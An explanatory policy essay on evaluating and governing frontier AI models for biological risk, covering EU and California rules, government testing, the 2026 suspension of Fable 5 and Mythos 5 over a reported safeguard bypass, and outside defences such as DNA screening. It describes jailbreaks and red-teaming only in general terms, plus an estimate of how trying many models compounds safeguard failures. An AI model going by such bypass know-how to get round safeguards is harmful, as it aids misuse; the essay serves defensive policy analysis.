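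The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of showing that they comply, and those that don't sign have to show it some other way.

Under the Code, evaluators' tests should match the context in which people will use the model and the skill with which likely attackers could draw out its abilities. The developer must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. It must also update its report if the model's abilities or uses change materially, for instance because of new tools or more computing power per task. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before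 releasing the change.

Signatories also agree not to sell a model, or continue to develop or use it, until they have judged its risk acceptable. The Act itself mainly concerns models on the EU market, so it is less certain how far it applies to a model that only the developer's staff can use.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding and deals with internal use more directly. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they assess catastrophic risk before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use.

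SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests or require a separate result for each set of tools. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model, but can largely decide what counts as substantial. It's unclear whether loosening a classifier would count, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in August, because the model's weights stay the same.

Under the law, a developer that breaks its published framework can face a fine. However, developers can weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

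### Government testing

Governments also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its chemical and biological team studies what AI systems can do and how well their safeguards work. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the EU's AI Office had hired a consortium that includes SecureBio and GovAI to develop evaluations to help it implement the AI Act. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI.

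An outside test has limited effect if the developer can ignore the results. SecureBio complains that American companies often define what evaluators may test and have no obligation to act on the findings. It wants the federal government to require independent biological evaluations of any model the government buys or deploys, and to give some legal protection to developers that submit their models and address the risks found. Such a rule would bring SecureBio more work, but would also make it harder for developers to set themselves easy tests.

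In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the government's description, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will start by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Model testing will remain AISI's job, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that AISI will get an extra £120 million.

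The laboratory has £100 million of public money and commitments worth up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute computing and model credits, technical support and trusted access to their models, so the laboratory will depend on their products. This seems fine for vaccine research, but it would be a conflict of interest if the government later asked the laboratory to judge those companies' models.

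### When a test result expires

A test result can go out of date even if the test was excellent and the model's weights have not changed. The table lists the main events after which a developer should test again.

| Event | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets new tools | Capability results from tests without those tools | The model and the tools together |
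| The provider relaxes a safeguard | Results on how much dangerous help gets through | The old and new safeguards on the same hazardous prompts, followed by fresh red-teaming |
| Users can afford more computing power per task | The upper bound on the model's ability | The hardest tasks, with a larger budget |
| The provider opens the model to more people | Estimates of who might misuse it, and results from vetting a narrower group | Vetting and monitoring, with the new kinds of users |
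| Someone steals the weights | Any argument that depends on the provider's safeguards | What the model can do after hostile retraining, unless the developer already knows |
| An open model reaches the same level | The claim that safeguards keep the ability away from the public | The open model, after adapting it as an attacker would |

When an agent gets new tools, it needs new tests as well as another run of the old benchmark. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends testing an agent and its tools as a complete system. Testers would check whether the agent breaks a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces, whether early errors spread, and whether somebody can interrupt it.

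The amount of computing an attacker can afford can grow without any decision by the developer. If the price of running a model halves, an attacker can make twice as many attempts with the same money. Tests run only at today's typical computing budget could then underestimate the risk, so it would be wise to test well above that budget from the start.

Testing a model after its weights have been stolen is too late to protect anyone. The developer of a hosted model should therefore estimate in advance what a capable team could do with the weights, so that after a theft it can quickly warn the government what the thieves might be able to do.

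Repeating every test after every small change would be impractical, especially for human trials that take months. But small changes add up: after successive cuts to its biology blocks, Fable blocked perhaps a tenth as many requests as at launch. A developer could run a short set of tests after each change and repeat the full set once the total change since the last full evaluation passes some limit. The developer should set that limit before anyone proposes the changes.

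### How soon do open models catch up?

A developer has least control over the last event in the table. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a general index of AI ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025.

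Fable 5 was released on 9 June. If this average applied to biology, an open model would have reached its level around early October, and Anthropic's safeguards would have kept that level of ability from the public for only four months. That delay could still be valuable, because defenders would have had time to prepare and Anthropic would have had a newer model to protect.

But a general index may be a poor guide to the lag in biology, because it combines many kinds of tasks into one number and open models don't lag equally on all of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag in biology could be longer if open developers remove more biological data from training, or shorter if one of them trains heavily on such data.

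SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index combines several benchmarks relevant to biological risk, including laboratory troubleshooting and writing code for laboratory machines, but refusals can lower a model's score. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more of the questions. If closed models refuse more than open ones, comparing their scores would understate the gap in capability. A useful estimate would compare helpful-only closed models with open models that testers had adapted. Until somebody publishes one, developers should check the leading open models regularly and not assume they have four months.

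### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to a model already in public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

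The concern was cybersecurity, not biology. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass.

Anthropic also pointed to thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak. The company argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model, because no provider can prevent all of them. The government apparently disagreed, but gave no specific details of its concern in its letter.

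Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to, in the company's words, "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The group included over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The version with fewer safeguards returned first because the government trusted its users. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

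Mythos's weights did not change, so the tests of its underlying ability remained valid. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the classifier blocks that technique, but weak evidence that it blocks others. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

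The test results don't explain the government's decisions very well. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order must have rested mostly on the single bypass, on a stricter standard, or on something the government hasn't disclosed. A published rule for how serious a bypass must be to justify an order would have made the decision easier to predict and challenge.

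Anthropic has since promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity score for jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. These steps are useful but voluntary, and a severity score designed for software flaws may not suit biology. The Commerce Department can still reimpose its restrictions.

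SecureBio treats the episode as a warning. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and officials had raised their concerns informally. A similarly rushed decision about biology would probably go worse. An outside expert can often check a claimed software flaw within hours, but checking a claim about biological uplift might take months of laboratory work. The government would also have had far less power over an open-weight model, because people would have kept their copies.

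### Defences outside the model

RAND argued in August 2026 that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to help build a biological weapon. Of the nine measures it proposes, three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, one expands screening of people who order biological materials, and two detect misuse by monitoring AI use and sharing warnings between companies and governments. The other three aim to deter attacks through early warning, identification of those responsible, and fast response to outbreaks.

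Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but a state can often get around such barriers. RAND thinks raising the cost of an attack, or the chance of getting caught, is more likely to deter a state or a well-funded group.

DNA-synthesis screening is a safeguard outside the model that can help even after the model has given a dangerous answer. In this screening, companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is legitimate and whether the order contains a sequence of concern. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking the US government to make such screening universal, but it hadn't become law by late October, Hindustan Times reports. Developers therefore can't yet assume that every supplier screens its orders.

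Such a layer changes how much risk a model adds. In the earlier example, a public service added 0.01 successful attacks. If screening stopped 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the figure would fall to 0.002. But the developer mustn't apply this reduction if its estimate of the attacker's chance of success already assumes that suppliers screen their customers, because that would count the same protection twice. It also shouldn't apply the reduction when the attacker is a state that can make its own DNA.

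Testing one system alone can also understate the overall risk. Suppose 20 companies offer equally capable models, each with safeguards that fail in 5% of attempts, and the failures are independent. An attacker who tries all 20 has a 64% chance of getting help from at least one, even though every company could truthfully report a 5% failure rate. If all 100 attackers in the example did this, they would add about 0.13 successful attacks, nearly 13 times the figure for one service.

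No company can discover this by testing its own model more carefully. Companies would have to share warnings about people they had banned. This is one of RAND's measures, and it would need rules to protect innocent users. A developer's written argument should therefore state which outside defences it relies on and which other models an attacker could try. If one of those defences weakens, the developer has to reconsider its decision about access, even if its own system hasn't changed.

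Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". That leaves some time to build the outside layers, but RAND warns that several would become ineffective if the United States acted alone. An attacker could order from a supplier in a country without screening, so a developer that offers its model worldwide should base its access decision on the weakest screening an attacker could realistically face.
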